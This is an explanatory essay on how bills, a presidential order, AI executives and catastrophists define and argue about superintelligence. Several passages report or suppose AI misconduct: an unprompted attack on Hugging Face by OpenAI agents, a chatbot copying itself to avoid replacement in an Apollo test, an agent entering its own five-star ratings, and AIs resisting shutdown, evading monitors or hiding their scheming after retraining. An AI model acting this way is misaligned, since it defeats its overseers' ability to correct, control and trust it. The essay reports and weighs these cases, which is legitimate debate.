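A developer's duties under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill depend on the amount of computation used in training, not on the bill's definition of superintelligence. Anyone who develops a system using more than 10²⁶ operations in training would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over materials that could include the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers adjusted during training). A developer who refused, or who released such a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

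The office agent falls below that threshold, so its developers would have no duties to the Department of Energy even if it met the bill's definition of superintelligence. The developers of a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have the full set of duties. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

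The definition of superintelligence instead affects what the Department of Energy would tell Congress. Officials would assess whether the systems they test might approach superintelligence. If it seemed likely to arise, they would draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". A loose definition does less harm here than it would in a criminal law, because misjudging the office agent would only lead to an error in a report to Congress.

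MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), written by a supporter of the bill at an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, identifies two gaps in it. Developers need not disclose anything before they start training a system or before they use it inside the company. A superintelligence could be dangerous at both stages, well before any customer sees it. The first gap may be a little smaller than this suggests, since the bill's definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, and the Secretary could presumably ask such a person for information. But officials would first have to know there was something to ask about. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since it was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

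Sanders and Casar's bill attaches much heavier consequences to the word "superintelligence". If the office agent meets the definition, nobody could develop or deploy it, and the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise its destruction. A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as legal action that forces the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

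Even if the agent is not a superintelligence, its developers would have to pause work, because it took 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill's pause covers systems at or above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold. According to Stan, the pause would end when the new department had a full staff and clear rules, and companies would then need a charter from it to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

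The bill also has a category just below superintelligence, for systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Hawley and Blumenthal make self-modification a necessary part of superintelligence, while this category treats it as a sign that superintelligence may be coming. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, but Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. If it is a ban, its scope depends heavily on how the bill limits "deceive", because even a chatbot that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive humans.

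A developer would have trouble knowing in advance which rules applied. Engineers can count the operations they plan to use, but they learn what a system can do mostly by testing it after training. A company might aim for a system just short of superintelligence and overshoot. In their release, the sponsors describe penalties for those who attempt "to violate or circumvent" the rules, which suggests the penalties are aimed at deliberate offenders. A company that overshot by accident might escape the penalties but still have to destroy the system.

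*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some people who worry about superintelligence do not support it either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban.

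Trump's order would do nothing to the developers of either system, because it creates no duties for private parties and has no penalties, as Arnold & Porter advised companies. Its definition covers the most software but has the mildest consequences, which is probably why so few companies have had reason to fight it.

### Why Trump renamed AI

Trump first announced the change on 22 September 2026, in his address to the UN General Assembly. When he previewed the order a week later, he gave his reason as "it's not artificial. It's very powerful", MeriTalk reported. The order argues more carefully that today's most advanced systems do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that the government's vocabulary should reflect that, according to the full text that Hindustan Times printed. Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve the image of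 a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants, and the order cannot change the wording of a statute. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Arnold & Porter therefore recommends that companies be careful about which term they use in proposals and filings to agencies, but suggests that they may still want to use the old term when citing a law that contains it. A contractor may end up using both terms for the same software in one letter, with "super intelligence"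 in the body and "artificial intelligence" in the legal references.

The order's reasons concern "today's frontier systems", the most capable ones, but its definition covers every spam filter. Trump seems to have meant this definition to be provisional. He gave the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology 60 days to propose a legal definition that "reflects the capabilities described" in the order's opening section, and to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand upon or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. A definition that reflected those capabilities would probably exclude spam filters.

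Such a change could have large effects, since other federal laws rely on the current definition. Suppose a law requires an agency to list the AI systems it uses. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout federal law with the term "Super Intelligence," defined to cover only frontier systems, the agency might no longer have to list an older program that scores benefit claims, even though nobody had decided that the program no longer needed oversight.

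The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, so the adviser could have met the deadline even if there is no public text.

Trump's statements have gone well beyond the order. Arnold & Porter report that on 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty. On 28 November, the day of the deadline, he complained that the Fox News journalist Shannon Bream had used the old term. He added that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "Super Intelligence". The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported these remarks in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). The headline goes further than the quoted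 remarks, in which Trump did not specify who would have to use the term. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors, so it could conceivably require the term in company filings, but it has no power over the words television presenters use.

### Who uses the new name

Officials adopted the name quickly. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used it at the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech, before any order required it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, posted a notice that it was changing its communications. The White House put the name in the title of the voluntary accord it signed with six technology companies.

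Company leaders used different terms for the technology on their third-quarter earnings calls, about a month after the order, according to a comparison by the broadcaster CNBC cited in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, speaking for Tesla and SpaceX, switched to "super intelligence", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI".

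The comparison is weak evidence of who wants to please the president. Zuckerberg had named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, long before the order, so he had his own reasons to like the word. Microsoft's chief executive did not switch, though the company had been promoting the idea of "Humanist Superintelligence". Google's leaders signed the White House accord under its new name, while the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, kept saying "AI" to investors. The comparison does show that business leaders could still say "AI" after a month of official use of the new term.

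### The defence and the objections

The White House has a reasonable point about the old name. "Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, so a newcomer could take "artificial intelligence" to mean something that only looks like intelligence. A government may also choose its own vocabulary. Most people who use the word "superintelligence" don't define it, but Trump did, and under his definition "Super Intelligence" currently means only AI.

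Hardly anyone looks up a definition before forming an impression, and the White House chose the name for the impression it makes. In its fact sheet, the White House claims that the name conveys what the systems can truly do. Under the order's own definition, it can't, because the same name covers a frontier model and a spam filter. Tom's Guide raises a concern about people deciding whether to rely on a chatbot. The word may suggest to them that the system knows better than they do, and they may check its answers less carefully. This is plausible, but the article cites no test of it. Researchers could easily test it by giving two groups the same chatbot under the two names and counting how many errors each group catches.

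Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes from Trump's UN speech that he was unaware of the word's established meaning. The speech doesn't establish this, since he might have known the technical meaning and wanted its prestige. Trump told the General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", after announcing in the same speech that this was his new name for AI. Within a day, Casar replied that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people" and that Trump "says he wants to encourage it". Casar quoted Trump accurately but was using the word in its technical sense, not as a name for AI in general. The order spells the name as two words, which might help a careful reader tell the two meanings apart, but the difference could not be heard in the speech.

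## The optimistic case

Optimists about superintelligence usually argue that a lack of intelligence is what limits progress, that machines can supply more of it, that people will adapt gradually, and that any delay therefore means lost lives and wealth. The best-known versions of this argument come from people who build AI or invest in it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* through his firm, a16z, in October 2023. A year later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, the most detailed version of the optimistic case. Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published *Personal Superintelligence* seven weeks later.

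| Author | What he is describing | Problem to solve | What stands in the way | Who gains | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | AI in general | Preventable deaths, poverty | People who want to slow or regulate technology | Anyone whom AI saves or markets enrich | Free markets and no slowing down |
| Amodei, 2024 | "Powerful AI", which he defines | Disease and mental illness, among others | Slow experiments, poor data, laws and habits, the risks of AI | Patients and the next generation | Reduce the risks, improve clinical trials |
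| Altman, 2025 | Superintelligence, which he leaves undefined | Scarce intelligence and energy | Unsolved safety problems, concentrated ownership | Everyone with access | Solve alignment, then make access cheap and wide |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Mostly a personal assistant | People's limited power to pursue their own aims | Central control, new safety risks | The individual user | Give everyone an assistant, be careful with open source |

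### What they are promising

Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote employee would and work by itself for weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The number of copies of an AI matters as much as how clever each one is. Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to beat a group the size of 20,000 experts, who would do 200,000 years of work in ten years. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the same amount in about a week, if they could divide the work perfectly and never had to wait for anything. Amodei may therefore be describing a superintelligence, although he avoids the word for his main subject.

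Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" without saying what would count as success. He writes that ChatGPT is already, in some sense, more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. He is describing the system's reach, which an electricity grid also has, but a reader could easily take this as a claim about how well the system thinks.

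Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" for two things. He expects AI to make discoveries that nobody can imagine today, which sounds like the machine Good wrote about in 1965. But he also promises everyone an assistant that helps its user create things, have adventures and be a better friend, which a much weaker machine than Good's could do.

### Is intelligence what limits progress?

Altman calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters" on human progress but says little more about them. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. The other limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, inherent unpredictability, human constraints such as laws and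 habits, and the laws of physics.

He thinks extra intelligence would still help biology a great deal. He estimates that the field produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. Scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A small number of researchers make most such discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck.

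This evidence is fairly thin. CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight, and a list of successes leaves out the promising ideas that clever people pursued for years without result. The same scientists may also keep succeeding partly because early success brings them money and good students. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

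The obvious difficulty is that trials take time. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four for design and six for trials. If AI made design instantaneous, the drug would still take six years, so development would be less than twice as fast. Amodei answers that researchers could run many projects in parallel, and that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the highly effective COVID vaccines in nine months. His forecast therefore depends on AI designing much better drugs, as well as designing them faster.

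### Can machines supply it?

The optimists' evidence is strongest for this step. In his February post "Three Observations", Altman (2025) reported that the price of a given amount of text from OpenAI's models fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. He also wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. By that rule, if a model costs $1 billion, a model one step better might cost $10 billion, and a model two steps better $100 billion.

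Companies will keep paying only if each step up in intelligence is worth far more than the one before. Altman believes it is, and describes the value of steadily rising intelligence as "super-exponential". Unlike past prices, the value of a model that nobody has built can only be forecast.

Even if each answer uses little electricity, a breakthrough could use a lot. Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a second. In his September 2025 post "Abundant Intelligence", he guesses that curing cancer might take 10 gigawatts of computing, enough electricity for about 29 billion of those queries every hour.

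Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and events have supported this prediction. OpenAI has claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, treats the solution as a sign of how far two American companies have pulled ahead. But mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, so by Amodei's own reasoning, mathematics is one of the fields where extra intelligence should help most. Success there is therefore weaker evidence about medicine.

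### Will people adapt?

Altman writes that people can adapt "to almost anything". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will be getting rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He points to the industrial revolution, after which people found new work and new things to want. Zuckerberg also appeals to history, noting that 90 per cent of people were farmers 200 years ago.

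History shows that societies can absorb enormous changes, but it offers less reassurance that they can do so quickly. Altman imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year. If the move out of farming had also happened ten times faster, it would have taken 20 years instead of 200, which is less than one working life. Often it was farmers' children who left farming, not the farmers themselves, and 20 years leaves little time for that.

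Altman replies that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so living through it will feel manageable. This is a fair description of the curve, because if a system's abilities double every year, the next year always adds as much as all the years before it, and no single year stands out. But faster progress does not shorten the time people need to retrain, which for a nursing course is still about three years.

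Altman's plan for sharing the gains is to make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated". That would help people who buy intellectual work more than those who sell it. A translator whose clients all have a free superintelligence has the same access as they do, but has lost her income. His "new policy ideas" would have to make up for losses like hers, and he does not say what they are.

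Adaptation also requires that people can survive and correct mistakes. Altman concedes that "some things will go really wrong" and trusts society to learn from them, which catastrophists think will be impossible if control fails. He does put solving the alignment problem first, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Whether his singularity is gentle depends on that guarantee, and he offers no method for achieving it. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it plainly won't be.

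### The cost of delay

If superintelligence would cure diseases, people will die waiting for it. Marc Andreessen draws the harshest conclusion from this in a manifesto passage reprinted by TechRadar. He names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, and he calls preventable deaths that result from holding AI back "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) describes the manifesto as an unusually brash attack on efforts to regulate technology.

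Altman makes a softer version of the argument about computing power. He suggests that with 10 gigawatts, AI might either cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and says that nobody wants to choose between them, "so let's go build". He introduces both achievements with "maybe", but the choice feels painful only to readers who already assume that either would work.

"Murder" is the wrong word, since murderers intend their victims to die, but the claim that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths is more serious. Even so, it can't settle whether to delay without an estimate of what the delay would achieve. Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to 10 million more deaths. The world has about 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the risk of human extinction by an eighth of a percentage point. Someone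 who expects a larger reduction should favour waiting, even if they accept everything Andreessen says about cures, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that developers would waste the extra year, should not.

Fortune (2023) further objected that AI might also end lives, and that hardly anyone was calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. A government could restrict superintelligence and leave narrow programs such as AlphaFold alone. The restriction would then delay only the cures that narrow programs could not find. Amodei would reply that those are most of the cures, because he expects the largest gains from an AI that does everything a biologist does, including choosing the experiments.

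### Who controls a personal superintelligence?

Zuckerberg says unnamed others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". His plan is for Meta to put superintelligence in people's hands instead. The usual worry about superintelligence is that nobody could control it, but a personal assistant also raises the question of whether the user or the company is in charge.

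Zuckerberg imagines glasses that see what their wearer sees and hear what she hears all day. Meta would presumably train the assistant inside them and could change it with an update. If she asks it which phone to buy, she has to trust that it is serving her aims and not Meta's. Open source would be one protection, since people could inspect a model, alter it and run it themselves. But Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to* (Nolan, 2025) reads this as a sign that the company may open-source less. His reason is safety, and it is a good one, because anyone who can alter a model can remove its safeguards. But keeping models closed also leaves the user more dependent on Meta.

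Altman cites social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because, he says, they exploit users' short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Meta owns two of the largest, Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI launched its own video app, Sora, less than four months after he wrote this, and Altman admitted to "some trepidation" about how addictive such a service could become.

Zuckerberg does not discuss how to handle conflicts between people's aims, which would remain a problem even if every assistant were perfectly loyal. If a landlord and a tenant in a dispute each have a superintelligence working for them, somebody still has to decide what the assistants may do to win.

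### Promising and warning at once

Amodei has always combined optimism with concern about AI's risks. In 2024 he wrote that he focuses on risks because they are all that stands between humanity and a "fundamentally positive future". His January 2026 essay on those risks, "The Adolescence of Technology", repeats the definition of powerful AI from "Machines of Loving Grace" word for word. The same expertise in biology that might allow such a system to cure cancer might also allow it to help a terrorist build a biological weapon. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised both the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 and the later enthusiasm for AI's opportunities, which he thought ignored its dangers.

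On 12 September 2026 he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He nevertheless wants companies to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons:

- **Recursive self-improvement.** He writes that this is the main reason why AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer.
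- **The Hugging Face incident.** A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Training would continue. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He considers today's models worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce risk.

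Amodei in effect accepts Andreessen's premise but rejects his conclusion. By his own forecast, a slower pace means some patients will die before their cure arrives. He judges that the added safety justifies the delay, though he doesn't estimate the number of deaths or the gain in safety.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, as Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, records. The next day he parted from Amodei on one point. Amodei thinks some coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. Altman wrote that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

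Promise and warning are consistent if the danger depends on how people build the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz answers that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Careful work has kept today's models mostly safe, but it may not be enough for a superintelligence. Amodei's case for building AI at all rests heavily on the assumption that people can make the risks small, and on his belief that authoritarian states would build it if democracies stopped.

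### The charge of commercial interest

All four authors stand to profit from AI, and critics have pointed this out in response to both the promises and the warnings. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter for readers who favour growth and technology, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likens many of his statements to sales pitches.

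Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the fullest case against the warnings. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, whose rivals would have to adopt testing that it already does. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that the embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. In his view, bank supervision works because the law requires it.

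Amodei anticipated some of this criticism. In 2024, he explained that he wrote little about AI's benefits partly because company leaders who do so can sound like propagandists. In his November essay, he adds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, which would answer Karpf's point about enforcement but not, by itself, his point about pay. He insists that complying with new rules should not protect AI companies from lawsuits, a position that could cost Anthropic a lot of money.

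A commercial motive does not make a claim false, and it is particularly hard to test for in what executives say, because it could explain both promises and warnings. Promises attract investors, while warnings make the product sound powerful and may bring rules that burden competitors. Actions that go against a company's own interests are better evidence of sincerity, and these are mixed. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. On the day he endorsed pacing, Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given concerns about safety. But International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that his finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come "as early as 2027", so he may not have given up much.

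## The catastrophist case

Amodei thinks careful development can make the risks of AI very small, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody yet knows how to be careful enough. Yudkowsky and Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the best-known version of the catastrophist case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default.

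Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques, a condition that their book's title omits but a sympathetic review, *Book Review*, spells out. They do not claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible. They argue that developers cannot give an AI precisely the goals they intend, that an AI with other goals would seek resources and resist correction, that a superintelligence would win the resulting conflict, and that people would get no second attempt.

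### Training shapes behaviour

Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, not by writing its goals into it line by line. They cannot yet read those numbers well enough to tell what its goals are. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case, therefore describes AIs as "grown" rather than designed.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent on customer ratings. As long as only helpful answers earn high ratings, an agent that aims to help will behave the same as one that aims for high ratings, so the company cannot tell from its agent's behaviour which kind it has. The difference appears only if the agent later gains access to the ratings database and can enter five stars itself.

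MIRI's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but the people it produced mostly want other things, such as sugar and fat. Those tastes once led people to nourishing food but now lead them to junk food. Soares drew the same comparison on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that an AI that mostly does what its developers want in training may do something very different once it is more capable.

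Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* compares AI development to the domestication of animals, because developers choose which systems to keep and favour friendly, obedient ones. MIRI's researchers reply that a trainer can teach a tiger not to eat people, but it still doesn't share their wish to survive. Developers have an advantage over breeders and trainers because they can copy a system and test it under thousands of conditions, but they can test only the conditions they can think of and create. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) describes much recent progress in making AI do what people intend, yet its answer to whether researchers will finish in time is "very likely not".

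### Resisting correction without an instinct to survive

An AI that runs a long project has to keep going when its plans fail. MIRI's researchers think this persistence would also make it dangerous. They point to the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on opponents and finds another plan whenever they block its first. They argue that an AI that pursued a goal in the physical world as persistently would treat anyone trying to switch it off or change its goal as an obstacle.

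A superintelligence could use energy and raw materials for almost any goal. People need many of the same resources, and MIRI's researchers compare humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without hating it. Some optimists reply that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with, because in economic theory even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI's researchers answer that this argument fails if the superintelligence would gain more by taking over than by trading. They note that after the car arrived, people turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

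Critics object that designers need not build a system that wants to survive. Human Progress points out that no chess program resists being switched off, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. Its article recommends giving a system goals that apply only while it is running and a rule against resisting shutdown. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell adds that if you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't accumulate all the world's resources to make sure of getting it.

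In Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, a system would protect itself even without a survival instinct if it worked out that it could not reach its goal once switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In one of the objections in Quanta Magazine, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that an AI could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body. Their argument answers this objection because a system can protect itself as a means to an end without caring about itself.

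Goals with a time limit are harder for the catastrophists to dismiss. They have to rely on their claim about training, that an engineer can write the limit into the instructions but cannot be sure the system has adopted it. Stockfish doesn't resist being switched off because its program represents nothing beyond the chessboard, so it is poor evidence about an agent that can read an email announcing its own shutdown. But it does show that a system can pursue one task relentlessly without pursuing everything that way.

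The experimental evidence is weaker than some catastrophists have made it sound. Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when researchers were about to replace it, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine reviewed the transcripts of such a test by the research group Apollo Research. The researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and had supplied a company email explaining how it might copy itself. The test is evidence that a system may protect itself when told that nothing else matters, but not that it would do so unprompted. However, a careless customer could easily write a similar instruction.

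Quanta Magazine's article appeared in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack is better evidence that agents can do serious harm while pursuing a task, but it does not establish that they were trying to survive.

### "Completely unable to compete"

In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two levels of AI. A "superhuman" AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though perhaps only slightly. A superintelligent AI "vastly outstrips human intelligence". They assume that individuals and real-world groups are "completely unable to compete with superintelligent AI in any practically important domain".

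Their claim that a superintelligence would win depends on this definition. War, persuasion and computer security are all practically important domains, so people who fought such a superintelligence would lose by definition. MIRI's *The Problem* likewise defines superintelligence as surpassing humans in military capacity, among others. Neither definition requires the system to be harmful, since a system that nobody could defeat might still be kind. Both imply that the superintelligence would win, but the catastrophists must still show that someone could build such a system and that its goals would be bad.

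Yudkowsky and Soares also call superintelligence "plausibly overkill", because they think a weaker AI could cause human extinction. The AIs in the book's takeover story start out only somewhat smarter than people. The definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee that a weaker system would win. The invented system that won 98 tasks out of 100 beat coordinated teams of experts on only 20. Whether it could take over would depend on which 20 tasks those were, how many copies were running and how soon people noticed.

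A critic can therefore complain that the argument depends mostly on imagining a vast intelligence. A catastrophist can say the machine would be clever enough to get round any obstacle someone names. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that anyone can predict Stockfish will beat an ordinary player at chess, even though nobody can predict its moves. That is true of a normal game, but a competent player would beat Stockfish if it began with only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces. MIRI's researchers think the machine would have an even greater advantage in the real world than in chess because the real world offers many more possible moves, but people would begin with all the factories, armies and power stations.

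They suggest picturing a superintelligence, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and make another 200 years of scientific progress every week. A week at that speed does contain about 192 years of thinking, but they concede that testing would slow the development of technology, much as a car that is 100 times faster does not make grocery shopping 100 times faster. A catastrophist who expects decisive new weapons within months has to show that experiments would not cause long delays, as does Amodei's forecast of rapid cures.

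People would also have more time to respond if AI spent years near human level. MIRI's researchers cite the board game Go, in which they say programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Progress in chess was slower, with nine years between a computer's first tournament win over a grandmaster, in 1988, and Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one participant suggested saying only that people usually cannot compete within "a handful of years" of AI catching up. Another replied that this "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover".

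### No second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, when an AI "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". They compare this to testing a co-worker called Bob before making him dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first is a poor test because the townspeople can still beat him up. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likens the problem to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere.

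*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that this assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is not superintelligent and AI that is. In the discussion of the post, an alignment researcher instead imagines a long series of Bobs who start as interns, become managers and then mayors, and get a country only after years of real responsibility. To take everyone by surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects people to see many increasingly large failures first, and thinks that if disaster comes, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

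Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that companies can improve their safeguards along the way because they release a series of models, each somewhat better than the last.

Defenders of the book accept that earlier failures teach something. But they argue that a developer who catches an AI scheming and retrains it cannot tell whether it has stopped or learned to hide better, because an AI that cannot yet win has good reason to behave. Small error rates would also matter more with a superintelligence. If monitors catch 99 per cent of harmful attempts by today's models, a missed attempt might mean a deleted database. If a superintelligence made 100 independent attempts at a takeover under the same monitoring, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 63 per cent.

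The gradualists can answer that monitors will improve too, with AI's help. MIRI's researchers call it unsound to rely on unaligned AIs for this, because an AI capable enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, another review of the book, finds that argument coherent but disagrees about how capable an AI must be to do such work, and admits that neither side can offer much more than analogies.

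The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that researchers should concentrate on cases where trial and error breaks down, since people would probably survive the others anyway. That is sensible advice about what to work on, but it gives no reason to think such cases are likely. The Hugging Face attack supports the gradualists in one respect, because it was a serious failure that people saw and survived. It will support them much more if developers can show they have removed the cause.

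### Near-certain and probable disaster

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. *The Problem* quotes lower figures from Hinton, who said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he put "the existential threat" at more than 50 per cent.

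Hinton may not have changed his mind between these statements, because the second has no time limit and "existential" can include disasters short of extinction. His 10 per cent also covers futures in which nobody builds superintelligence. If he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that someone would build it within 20 years, and saw no other way for AI to wipe out humanity, his figure would mean a 20 per cent chance of extinction once it existed. That 20 per cent is the figure to compare with the prediction in Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

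Yoshua Bengio shares the concern but does not treat disaster as the expected result. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he speaks of advancing "safely" towards superintelligence once scientists know how to design systems that cannot harm people. MIRI's researchers also do not rule out building it one day, but they think learning how could take several generations of researchers.

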